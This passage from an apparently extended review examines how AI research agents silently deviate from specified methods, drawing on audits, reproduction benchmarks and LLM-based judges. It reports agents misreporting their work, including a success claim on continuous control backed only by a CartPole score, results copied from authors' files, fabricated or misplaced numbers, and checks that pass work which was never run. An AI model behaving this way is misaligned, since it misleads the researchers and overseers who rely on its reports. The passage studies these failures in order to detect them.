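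The pseudocode in the appendix is much less strict than this. Its numerical check only tests whether the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the method, and the final decision never uses the outcome. The language model receives the claims and the agent's report, but not the code. The structural check only tests whether the named components exist in the script, so a component that is defined but never called would pass, like the unused temperature scaling in one of the AI Scientist-v2 manuscripts. The DPR contract names no components, so the structural check has nothing to look for. If the real program works like the pseudocode, ABE-Ralph will miss many of the substitutions it was built to find.

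### What the audit found

Yu and colleagues ran ABE-Ralph on 30 reproduction tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. They report a "robust execution rate" of 93%, but only 13 of the 30 runs had no faults. The other 17 had 33 faults in total.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | Only 4 of 12 planned conditions finished |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 | An image classifier trained on a small dataset without the pretraining it depends on |
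| Missing or replaced method | 5 | A language model tuned on different tasks from those in the paper |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | A network that did better with some of its depth removed |
| Wrong names in the results file | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

Not all of the 17 runs are cases of drift. In four of them, the only fault was missing results. A misnamed entry is inconvenient but isn't a scientific error. Eleven runs had a missing or replaced method or a changed protocol, and even these include two in which the agent never ran the baseline.

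The clearest cases show that a small substitution can change a lot. PEGASUS is a summarization model distinguished by a special form of pretraining. When the pretrained weights failed to download, the agent trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples for three epochs. PEGASUS then scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, though the original paper's claims imply that it should beat both. The comparison tested how fast an untrained network learns, which PEGASUS has no special advantage in. In a reproduction of ColBERT, a search model, the agent left out hard negatives, which are misleading passages used to teach the model to tell relevant text from text that only looks relevant.

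The paper gives two accounts of a run on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. According to the main text, the generator didn't work, so the agent replaced it with an exact-match string lookup, which matched the metrics without any training. According to the appendix, the generator answered from memory whenever the search failed, and got 1.8% of answers exactly right, against 42.1% when the search succeeded. Only the first account would make this a case of a replaced method. A careful programmer might add the fallback in the second account to a product so that users always get an answer, but in an experiment it combines the results of two systems. If the search worked half the time, the average would be about 22%, which isn't the accuracy of either system.

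Yu and colleagues also list the DPR run as a fault in the main text but as clean in the appendix. They report no comparison with human labels, so ABE-Ralph's recall and false-flag rate are unknown, and "clean" means only that the audit found nothing.

All 30 agents could see the contract as they worked, so writing down the method did not stop them from departing from it. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 on the team's composite measure, against 51.0 for Claude Code with equivalent instructions, but that measure mostly rewards tidy, complete code that doesn't crash. In an ablation that deleted instructions from the agent's prompt, the average score fell by 5.5 points without the language model's review and by only 0.7 without the numerical check. These results show which instructions helped the agent, but they are weak evidence of which check catches drift.

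### Bug or undisclosed choice

Whether a simplification is a fault depends on what the experimenter had agreed to. The DPR contract explicitly allows smaller batches, fewer epochs and pretrained weights. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, want each study to declare beforehand whether batch size may be changed, because a change that can look like routine engineering can also alter how a network learns.

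As far as the records show, the zero rewards and the detached loss in the Dreamer project were bugs. The zeros were probably a placeholder that the agent forgot to replace. The move to an actor-critic was deliberate, and the agent recorded it in its notes, but it would have become an unreported shortcut if a paper had then described a tree search. In the Hanabi project, the disclosure was a code comment that described the script as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton", meaning a bare first version. Someone who read only a paper about the project might not know this.

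One ABE-Ralph run is worse than any of these. The agent was reproducing PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and all nine runs on continuous control tasks crashed. The agent still reported success on continuous control, based on its score on CartPole, a simple task in which the only actions are left and right. The CartPole score was real, but nothing supported the claim about continuous control, so that claim was close to fabrication.

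For most of the other runs, Yu and colleagues don't quote what the agent's report said about the change. They define silent protocol changes as ones that the agent did not note in its final report, yet their program sorts faults by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "substituted". This search can find a change only if some text mentions it, so the best-hidden substitutions are the most likely to be missing from the count.

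Newer agents still write up methods they did not implement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found mismatches between the described method and the code in 72.1% of 800 research runs by eight agents, including one based on Claude Opus 4.8. An AI judge made these assessments, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human experts (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement). The evidence was usually in files the agent itself had produced.

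Omissions are harder to spot than contradictions if the reader doesn't have the plan. Waks and Glocker planted one fault in each of eight small study packages and showed them to 18 language models without the approved plan. Seventeen models noticed that the compared conditions had received unequal budgets, but only one noticed that a required results file was missing. The models had instructions to abstain if they lacked information, so many may have behaved correctly. Leaving out ColBERT's hard negatives is a similar omission, because nothing in the remaining code looks wrong.

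Waks and Glocker propose that people approve both the plan and a policy for changing it. The agent could adapt freely within set limits, but changes beyond them would need new approval or count only as exploratory work. They have built only part of this system. Under such a policy, the Lossfunk agent could have reduced its search depth if the plan allowed it, but it would have had to ask before dropping the tree search.

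## Measuring whether agents implement published methods faithfully

Most of the projects described so far tested new ideas, so nobody had a finished version of the method to compare the code with. Published papers provide a description of the method that the agent didn't write, known results, and often the original code. Researchers have used such papers to measure implementation fidelity in three ways. They delete functions from the original code and have an agent rewrite them, have an agent rebuild the work and compare the outcome with the paper, or check the agent's code against a list of statements from the paper.

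### Rewriting deleted functions

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduced the AutoExperiment benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took the code of four machine-learning papers and selected 85 functions that the experiments needed to run, averaging about 26 lines each. For each task, they deleted one or more of these functions and gave the agent the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with all its numerical results removed. The agent had to write the missing code, run the commands and report the results. It passed only if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced. Tasks with one missing function had about six results to match.

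The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models scored close to zero. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Much of the drop is also expected simply because the agent has to get more functions right. An agent that gets each function right 36.5% of the time, independently, gets two right about 13% of the time. The mix of papers may also affect the results. One paper supplied 33 of the 85 functions, and because the number of combinations grows quickly, it accounts for 54% of all possible pairs but 86% of all possible groups of five. If Kim and colleagues sampled evenly from the possible tasks, most of the tasks in their hardest setting came from that paper.

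AutoExperiment also gives a rough idea of how often code runs but is wrong. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. Debugging led to working code in 29.1% of runs and to code that was also correct in 18.6%. If the 18.6% are part of the 29.1%, as the paper's wording suggests, more than a third of the repaired programs ran but gave wrong results. Some of these may not contain a silent bug, since an agent could also fail by misreporting a correct output. But the figure leaves out programs that ran on the first attempt and were wrong.

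The benchmark may not measure fidelity to a paper. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it could not, a difference of one task in 85. The surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. The paper became important only as more functions were removed, and agents without it failed every task when four were missing.

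Comparing results can also miss bugs with small effects. In the reported case, the old Keras bug with unequal batches changed the loss by less than 2%, well within AutoExperiment's tolerance. A unit test, which calls a single function with chosen inputs and compares the output with a known answer, could detect this bug and show where it was. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists two benchmarks from 2025 that score rewritten research functions this way, LMR-Bench and SciReplicate-Bench. But a unit test covers only the inputs someone thought of, and it needs a trusted function to supply the answers.

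Neither kind of scoring tests much beyond the deleted functions, because the published code already loads the right data, trains the right baselines and computes the right metric. An agent that starts with an empty folder must do all of this itself.

### Rebuilding the work from the paper

PaperBench (2025) was an early test of whether agents could replicate papers from scratch. It used 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and agents could not see the original code. A language model graded each attempt against a rubric, a tree of specific requirements that the benchmark's makers had written with the papers' authors.

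A rubric can detect departures from a paper's method that don't visibly affect the output. Hu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five of PaperBench's development papers, and its code met 335 of 647 requirements. One script processed 295 prompts from a test set instead of the required 1,199. One network had a layer with 64 output channels instead of 32. In a third project, a function extracted the optimiser's internal state, as the paper required, but the training script never called it to save that state. None of these departures would raise an error. The overall scores are harder to interpret than the individual verdicts. One attempt met 29 of its 36 requirements but scored 0.238 out of 1, presumably because the unmet requirements had most of the weight.

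*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on a single number instead of a rubric. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, it uses the experiment that needs the fewest resources while supporting the paper's central claim. One target is the 79.42% accuracy that a method for adapting an image model reaches on satellite pictures. The agent is told which number to reproduce but must work out the experimental settings from the paper. It succeeds if it runs the experiment itself and its result falls within the tolerance stated in the paper, or within 5% if the paper states none. Some targets require only that the agent beat a baseline or pass a threshold.

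The papers fall into three groups according to what the authors released. Four agents tried each paper once.

| Agent | Code, data and model weights released | No weights | No code | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 3.03 |

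Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these percentages don't describe the strongest agents of 2026. All four agents did worst when they had no code to start from. The effect of missing weights is less clear, since only DeepSeek's success rate fell when it had to train the model itself.

The reasons for failure are more informative than the rates. A language model read the record of each run and assigned it one main outcome. The table below groups the agents into two pairs, the two with the higher mean scores and the two with the lower, with 200 runs per pair.

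| Main outcome | Stronger pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the number | 49 | 23 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the number | 53 | 23 |
| Wrote its own version and never checked it | 20 | 43 |
| Ran a different experiment | 19 | 27 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or split | 21 | 17 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 6 | 25 |
| Got stuck on installation problems | 5 | 19 |
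| Never started the experiment | 7 | 6 |
| Reported a number from the authors' files | 4 | 5 |
| No label | 16 | 12 |

Visible failures, where a run stops early, gets stuck or never starts, fell from 50 in the weaker pair of agents to 18 in the stronger pair. Unchecked versions, different experiments and wrong models or datasets, which usually still produce a plausible number, fell only from 87 to 60. This is weak evidence, with four agents and one run per paper, but it suggests that visible failures decline faster than silent ones as agents improve.

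Not all of the 147 runs in those three rows contain a silent bug. An unchecked version might happen to be correct, and running a different experiment can be a deliberate choice. One agent, implementing a paper on circuits (the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task), chose a different condition from the specified one before writing any code, because it was easier to implement. The agent reported the number from that condition and never measured the specified one. That is a shortcut, and whether it counts as unreported depends on what the agent's report said. The nine runs in which the agent reported a number from the authors' files are closer to fabrication. The agent's own result had missed the target, and it submitted a better one from the repository.

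The most common mistake was to implement the method without comparing any part of it with a number in the paper. In one case, MiniMax-M2.7 built a baseline that scored 54.21%, while the paper gave 61.4% for the same baseline. The agent printed both figures and carried on. When it added the paper's method, accuracy fell to 40.82%, against a target of 65.9%. The seven-point gap in the baseline, which was available to the agent before the run ended, meant that something in the shared code was probably wrong. The same mistake occurred in the Dreamer project at Lossfunk, where the baseline was 95% below published results.

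When agents in successful runs had to rebuild a component, they usually compared it with a figure from the paper before using much computing time on it. A lack of computing time doesn't explain why other agents skip this check, because failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average. Agents in successful runs were also more likely to run the paper's main script (58 of 73 runs, against 160 of 299 failed runs). The use of small trial runs differed less between the two groups, at 62% of successful runs and 49% of failed ones, which makes sense if trial runs mostly show that the code doesn't crash.

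### Checking the code claim by claim

A single result shows that something is wrong but not where. SA-Bench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, checks the code itself for semantic drift, which they define as generated code that "silently diverges from the paper's specifications". Unlike implementation drift, the term describes only the finished code, regardless of how it was produced.

Hu and colleagues split 30 papers from three conferences in 2025 into 1,491 claims, each of which covers one decision that a reader can find in the paper and check in the code. Language models proposed the claims, and human reviewers corrected them and rejected about 17%. The claims are of four kinds:

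- numerical settings, such as a learning rate or the width of a layer (523 claims)
- formulas and steps of the method (503)
- the experimental protocol, meaning datasets, baselines and metrics (300)
- the order of steps, where the paper states one explicitly (165).

A language model, GPT-5.5, then searches the agent's code for each claim and gives it a score. A faithful implementation gets 1, a minor deviation 0.75, the omission of an important part 0.5, and the replacement of the core mechanism 0.25. A claim gets 0 if the code doesn't implement it or contradicts it. The score for a paper is the average over its n claims,

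S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Four models each ran in three scaffolds, the software that organises a model's steps. The minimal scaffold lets the model read files and run commands in a loop. PaperCoder, designed for implementing papers, takes the model through planning, analysis and coding. OpenHands, designed for general software engineering, has the model run its code, read the errors and try again.

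| Model | Minimal scaffold | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 |

The best combination scored only 0.301. Numerical settings, which an agent can copy from the paper, averaged 0.290, and the experimental protocol averaged 0.160. Only 9.7% of numerical claims and 5.4% of method claims received full marks.

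These scores aren't rates of silent bugs, because missing code lowers them too. An absent baseline reduces the score as much as a wrong formula that gets 0, and in at least two runs GPT-4o with OpenHands produced no Python files. The agents also had no internet access and a nominal limit of 45 minutes per paper, though some runs took longer, so they had little chance of preparing nine video datasets. Among the claims that scored 0, Hu and colleagues classify 16% as stubs, which are unfinished placeholders, and 41% as mismatches, where the code used recognisable names from the paper for something unrelated. The mismatches are much more likely to mislead a reader.

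The examples from SAM 2, a model that tracks objects in video, show what the agents tended to write instead. The paper specifies an image encoder called Hiera, which processes the image at several resolutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a standard vision transformer, which works at one resolution. The paper also describes a memory mechanism that retrieves features from six earlier frames when processing the current one. Claude joined the features of all the frames and passed them through an ordinary attention layer. Both substitutes are common designs that could plausibly process video, but they would change what an ablation of the encoder or the memory measured. This is a problem for anyone using the code to find out why SAM 2 works.

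Hu and colleagues conclude that scaffolds aimed at getting code to run do little to improve fidelity. The results for the two strongest models support this. OpenHands added 0.005 to Claude's score and 0.014 to DeepSeek's, differences that could easily be noise because each combination of model and scaffold attempted each paper only once. But it added 0.093 to Gemini's score, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

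The scoring also explains part of the result. SA-Bench never runs the code, so fixing a crash doesn't directly raise an agent's score. In AutoExperiment, where a program that crashes can't report results, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 8.3% to 35.3% when it could choose its own steps and debug its code instead of following a fixed sequence. Error messages help an agent fix errors, but they don't show whether the encoder is the one in the paper, and neither OpenHands nor PaperCoder had a step that checked this. Hu and colleagues recommend adding such a step but did not test it.

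### One claim, from equation to verdict

One of the 30 papers, *Adjoint Matching*, is about fine-tuning models that generate pictures by gradually turning random noise into an image. The first method claim in its list is an equation for that process:

dX_t = b(X_t, t) dt + σ(t) dB_t

b(x, t) = κ_t x + (σ(t)²/2 + η_t) s(x, t)

Here X_t is the unfinished picture at time t. In each short step, the drift b moves it in a definite direction and B_t adds random motion of strength σ(t). The model's learned function s points towards more probable pictures. The numbers κ_t and η_t depend on how the model mixes noise and picture over time.

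Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the minimal scaffold, wrote the code being checked. One file, `sde_simulation.py`, contained the equation and its number in the paper, and another computed η_t and σ(t). But GPT-5.5 found no place where the code combined them into the drift b, and the code that generated images for evaluation used a deterministic version of the process. GPT-5.5 concluded that the components were present but the core mechanism was missing, and scored the claim 0.25.

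Looking at the pictures would probably not have revealed this. If σ is 0, the random term disappears and the drift becomes κ_t x + η_t s(x, t). In theory, this deterministic process produces the same distribution of pictures as the random one, because the extra term σ²/2 in the drift exactly offsets the spreading that the random motion causes. A deterministic generator can therefore make pictures well, but it is a poor substitute here because the paper's method treats fine-tuning as the control of a random process, and removing the randomness changes that problem.

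The verdict rests on GPT-5.5 not finding something, so the score is too low if the full drift was in a file that its search missed. The boundary between 0.25 and 0.5 is also unclear, because the same code could be described both as having the main parts and as lacking an important step. Moving one of the paper's 47 claims from 0.25 to 0.5 changes its average score by only about 0.005, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether this particular method was replaced or left unfinished.

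### How far to trust the judges

Language models produced all the rubric scores, claim scores and RECLAIM verdicts. Hu and colleagues had people check 200 randomly chosen verdicts, and GPT-5.5's score matched the human one in about 87% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a score should be 0.25 or 0.5. However, the checkers compared each score with the evidence, which may not reveal relevant code that the search never found.

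A simple filter scores about 30–40% of all claims as 0 before the judge, GPT-5.5, sees them. It does this, for example, when a keyword is missing from the code, so an agent could lose credit for a faithful implementation that uses another name. The filter is also hard to reconcile with the reported reasons for failure. Zeros make up 39% of all verdicts, so at least three quarters of them should come from the filter. Yet Hu and colleagues attribute 57% of the zeros to mismatches and stubs, based on the judge's written explanations. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the breakdown of failure reasons is less reliable than the overall scores.

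Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as their auditor. It reads the logs, traces each reported number to the command that produced it, and can recompute metrics from saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. Three people graded all 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The auditor scored an F1 of 0.82 against their verdicts. F1 combines the share of the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts that the graders agreed with and the share of the graders' "reproduced" verdicts that the auditor also gave. It is more useful than accuracy here because few runs succeeded, so an auditor that rejected every run would have been right about four times in five.

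If the people and the auditor each accepted 73 runs, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted about 60 of the same runs and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. This is good enough to compare a success rate of 41% with one of 12%, but not to settle whether a particular run succeeded. PaperBench reported a similar F1 of 0.83 for its judge, but for single rubric items rather than whole runs. Neither figure covers the failure labels in RECLAIM, which came from a separate reading of the logs.

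The auditor is still much more reliable than the agents' own reports. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, while the auditor found 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor found 27.

### What a matching number proves

Reproducing a paper's result within a set tolerance doesn't prove that the method was implemented correctly. One of the RECLAIM papers reports a task success rate of 98.6%. If the 5% rule applies, 93.7% also counts as a match, so a bug could more than quadruple the failure rate, from 1.4% to 6.3%, and still pass. The same rule could also reject a faithful implementation. Another paper's target is 6.30%, which allows a difference of only about 0.3 percentage points, and ordinary variation between seeds could exceed that.

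Meeting one of the looser targets is even weaker evidence that the agent implemented the method faithfully. For 21 of the 100 papers, the agent's result only has to beat a stated baseline, and for 14 it has to clear a threshold. Many wrong implementations could do that, especially if the baseline is too weak. Salunkhe and colleagues guard against this by having the auditor check the experiment as well as the number, but the auditor still accepted one run labeled mainly as measuring the wrong model or data. According to one account of the ABE-Ralph audit, an agent matched a paper's metrics using a string lookup in place of the text generator.

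A result that misses the target is just as ambiguous. In 76 of the 400 runs, more than the 73 that succeeded, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether a subtle mistake, an unlucky seed or different hardware was responsible, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines. Counting only matching numbers would group these runs with those in which the agent built the wrong method.

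Checking claims has the opposite weakness, because it shows where the code departs from the paper but not whether the departure matters. In the SA-Bench list for a reinforcement-learning paper, one claim gives a discount factor of 0.97. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the code has 0.99. The scoring rules treat a value within a factor of three of the paper's as a minor deviation, so this alone would barely lower the score. But the discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count, and they count over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is about 33 steps for 0.97 and 100 for 0.99, a threefold difference. Only a run can show whether this changes the result. A claim list therefore works best alongside a numerical result, which gives some idea of whether a departure matters.

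### The agent's mistake or the paper's

A mismatch between code and paper isn't always the agent's fault. Papers leave out details, and an agent that has to guess a missing setting can guess wrong even if it read the paper correctly. People also struggle to reproduce papers. Raff (2019), cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

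The benchmarks deal with this differently. Kim and colleagues used only papers that other researchers had already replicated and whose code they had run themselves, so an agent's failure is hard to blame on the paper. SA-Bench includes only claims that the paper states somewhere, so if the code contradicts one, the agent had the information and didn't use it. For example, the appendix of the same reinforcement-learning paper gives the number of training levels of a box-pushing puzzle as 900,000, while Claude's code used 10,000. Using fewer levels may be a sensible way to save time, but the paper wasn't underspecified. This design also means that SA-Bench can't detect bad choices for settings that the paper never mentions.

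How clearly a paper is written seems to matter even when it contains the necessary information. Papers with more claims tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.43). Hu and colleagues also had the impression that agents did best when a paper's method was in one algorithm box and its settings were in one table, and worst when these were spread over several sections of prose. They did not measure this and call it a hypothesis.

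RECLAIM has clearer cases where the authors share the blame. For seven papers, the released model's description or configuration file states a different setting from the paper. An agent that trusts the file is following the authors but still measures the wrong thing. The agent is also at fault, because a careful researcher would notice the conflict and report it, but even a close reading of the paper alone would not have prevented the error. The papers were also often vague about computing needs, and only 20 of the 100 estimates of computing time could come directly from the paper.

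Test conditions can also cause failures. Hu and colleagues attribute 8% of the zeros to baselines and datasets that a paper names but doesn't explain, such as the standard algorithm PPO. A researcher would look these up, but the agents in SA-Bench had no internet access. In RECLAIM, five of MiniMax's eight installation failures on papers with complete releases came from software packages that had no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors.

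Salunkhe and colleagues think that a careful human reproduction of the same papers would separate agent errors from errors in the papers, but it would take a great deal of work. Having several agents attempt each paper would take less, but a departure they all share may not mean that the paper is unclear. Agents often fall back on the same well-known designs, as in the SAM 2 examples, so several could make the same substitution even when the paper is clear about what to build.

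## Audits of open-ended research by 2026 agents

Two studies from 2026 again examined open-ended research, using much stronger agents than the one in the Siegen test and questions with no published answers. One used detailed checklists to grade 135 papers. In the other, researchers reviewed an agent's attempt at a question from their own unpublished work.

### Fifteen questions and three gates

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. The topics range from plasma physics to color perception, and every follow-up needs only a computer. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory. In one, the agent has to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so there is no score to maximize.

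Each of nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification listing every condition the judge would use to grade the work. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the harness relaunched it to review its workspace, up to five times. Each agent then submitted a paper, its code and its logs.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checked every submission against a list of yes-or-no items written for that question. The items are grouped into three gates, and a submission passes a gate only if it passes every item in it. The integrity gate covers whether the paper is truthful about the work, for example whether its numbers trace back to the logs and its method matches the code. The completeness gate covers whether the required files are present, such as a plan written before the evaluation ran. The third gate is the scientist's own standard, such as matching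 an older method's accuracy with half the data. Astra graded each submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

No submission passed all three gates, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. Of the 21 that passed the integrity gate, 11 were by Astra and 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI models, and 4 were by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents passed it. Only one submission, by Astra, was complete, and none met the scientific standard.

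### Which failures could be silent bugs

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories, and one submission can appear in several.

| Failure | All 135 papers | Astra (15) | Sol (15) | Opus 5.5 (15) | Other six agents (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 77 |
| Paper claims work that wasn't done | 68 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 61 |
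| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Misreported baselines | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed the integrity gate | 114 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 90 |

The first row is the most relevant to silent bugs. It covers two thirds of all submissions, close to the 72.1% that Fei and colleagues found with a different judge and other agents. Using held-out data in development is a problem of experimental design, though a bug in the script's data split could cause it. The other rows mostly concern reporting. The categories account for at most two of Astra's four failures, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

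A re-analysis in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) counted individual items instead of papers. Agents failed 52% of the items on whether the code matched the paper, 38% of those on whether numbers traced to a source, and 1% of those on hard-coded values. Astra failed none of the items on whether the code matched the paper, while the six weakest agents failed between 56% and 84% of theirs.

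A mismatch is not necessarily a bug, as four examples from the judge's explanations show. One paper claimed 400 training epochs where the logs show 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. Both claims are false, but the runs themselves may have worked correctly. A third paper described an "identical schedule" for conditions whose records show different schedules, which is more serious because the control condition then differed from the treated one in more than the intervention. The fourth described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. This looks most like a silent bug, although the agent could have dropped the term on purpose without saying so.

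The count of 90 therefore includes many papers whose code may be fine. It could also miss papers with real bugs, because the judge looks for disagreement between paper and code. If a script averages batches of unequal size wrongly and the paper reports only "mean loss", nothing in the paper contradicts the code.

### Two bugs in the logs

Lee and colleagues also inspected the logs of 64 submissions by the seven agents other than Astra and Opus 5.5. They were looking for bad research habits rather than bugs, but they describe at least two silent bugs.

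Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but its launch script included those families only at 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every run had finished. This script took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews of its work.

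The other bug was in Claude Opus 4.8's simulation of a quantum system. The agent had checked that its solver converged (finer solver steps no longer changed the answer) and that energy stayed constant once the system's settings stopped changing. Both checks passed, but about 200 steps later in its work, the agent realized that they were "blind to a constant coefficient error" and fixed the mistake.

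Such checks can miss this error. For example, if a program simulates a pendulum with gravity set to 8.9 instead of 9.8, its results will still converge as the time step shrinks, and the pendulum's energy will stay constant, because the program correctly solves the equations for weaker gravity. But each swing will take about 5% too long. To find the error, someone has to compare the period with a known value or read the constant in the code.

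The agent in the same project also took a shortcut. It had to test its method on two hardware layouts, but for two of the four benchmarks it skipped the runs on one layout because they needed a lot of compute. It argued that the results would equal ones it already had, and it edited the script that produces the paper's numbers to copy those instead. Its final check then wrongly reported a pass on all four benchmarks and both layouts, although the check's code had tested only one layout. The agent's argument may be correct, since it had confirmed it on the other two benchmarks, and it recorded the substitution in its log of attempts.

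Such lenient checking appeared in 58 of the 64 submissions. All six exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 submissions in the sample.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers were misplaced rather than made up. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and looked for each one in the agent's files. After they removed settings and other numbers that weren't results, 211 remained, of which 53 lacked support. For 47 of the 53, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 were not in the files, and some of those came from earlier literature. After the team adjusted for how it drew the sample, misplaced values made up about 81% of unsupported numbers.

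One paper gave 0.045 as the error of a new method, but in the files this was a standard deviation from another ablation. A fidelity of 0.9992 reported for the proposed method belonged to the baseline. One paper reported an overhead of 1.57, but the files contained that value only as a running time in seconds.

Some of the 85 papers whose numbers contradict the evidence may have silent bugs, depending on how the numbers got into the paper. An agent that copies the wrong line by hand has made a reporting error. But agents often have a script insert the values, and if that script reads the field for the standard deviation instead of the mean, the experiment code has a silent bug. The study didn't separate these two cases.

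Simply searching for a number in the agent's files doesn't catch these errors. In the labeled samples, that test accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number. Let C be the set of words near the number in the paper, and E the set of words in the name and location of a matching entry in the files. The score is

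s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|).

The program also scores ten decoys, made by shifting the number's last digit, so that 0.4583 becomes 0.4581, 0.4585 and so on. It certifies a number only if its score s is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and its files contained 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`. That match scored 0.38, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify the number.

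Of the 85 certified numbers, people judged 78 to be properly supported. But only about a third of properly supported numbers get a certificate, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A certificate also doesn't prove that the experiment was right.

The program needs no language model, so it is a useful check on the judge. In the 99 submissions it could process, it certified an average of 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other agents. Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. One possible reason is that the judge had only two or three items per paper on tracing numbers and may have checked little beyond the headline results.

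### A contestant as judge

The all-or-nothing rule makes the integrity gate very hard to pass, which exaggerates the failures of the three best agents but doesn't explain those of the other six. Submissions averaged about 18 integrity items each. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each item would pass all 18 only 15% of the time. Opus 5.5 passed about 90% of its items, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed the gate. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, Opus 5.5 and Sol would each have had 9 papers pass, and Astra 13. The other six agents would still have had none, because they passed only 54–67% of their items.

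Another weakness is that Astra judged its own papers and came first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric, and it passed 12 on integrity, compared with Astra's 6. The headline figure of 114 failures therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert.

The ranking seems more robust. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then those of the open-weight models. Opus 5.5 was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though this could be chance, and it still ranked OpenAI's first. This, together with the number-tracing program, makes it unlikely that Astra's lead is just favoritism. It is harder to rule out that Astra misses the same kinds of bugs when judging code as when writing it, and its perfect record on matching code and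 paper rests largely on its own verdict.

Human experts checked some of the judge's work, but they reviewed papers rather than code, which matters most here. Lee and colleagues gave each scientist three anonymous papers and compared the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about papers missing their goal. However, a comparison based on criticisms doesn't measure how often the judge fails work that is fine. Tests with known faults give a better idea of how reliable such judges are.

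### Two rejected papers with working code

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges to evaluate papers written by agents. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional GPU credit. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

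One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in their harness, which the team had to do. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Of the 11 collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

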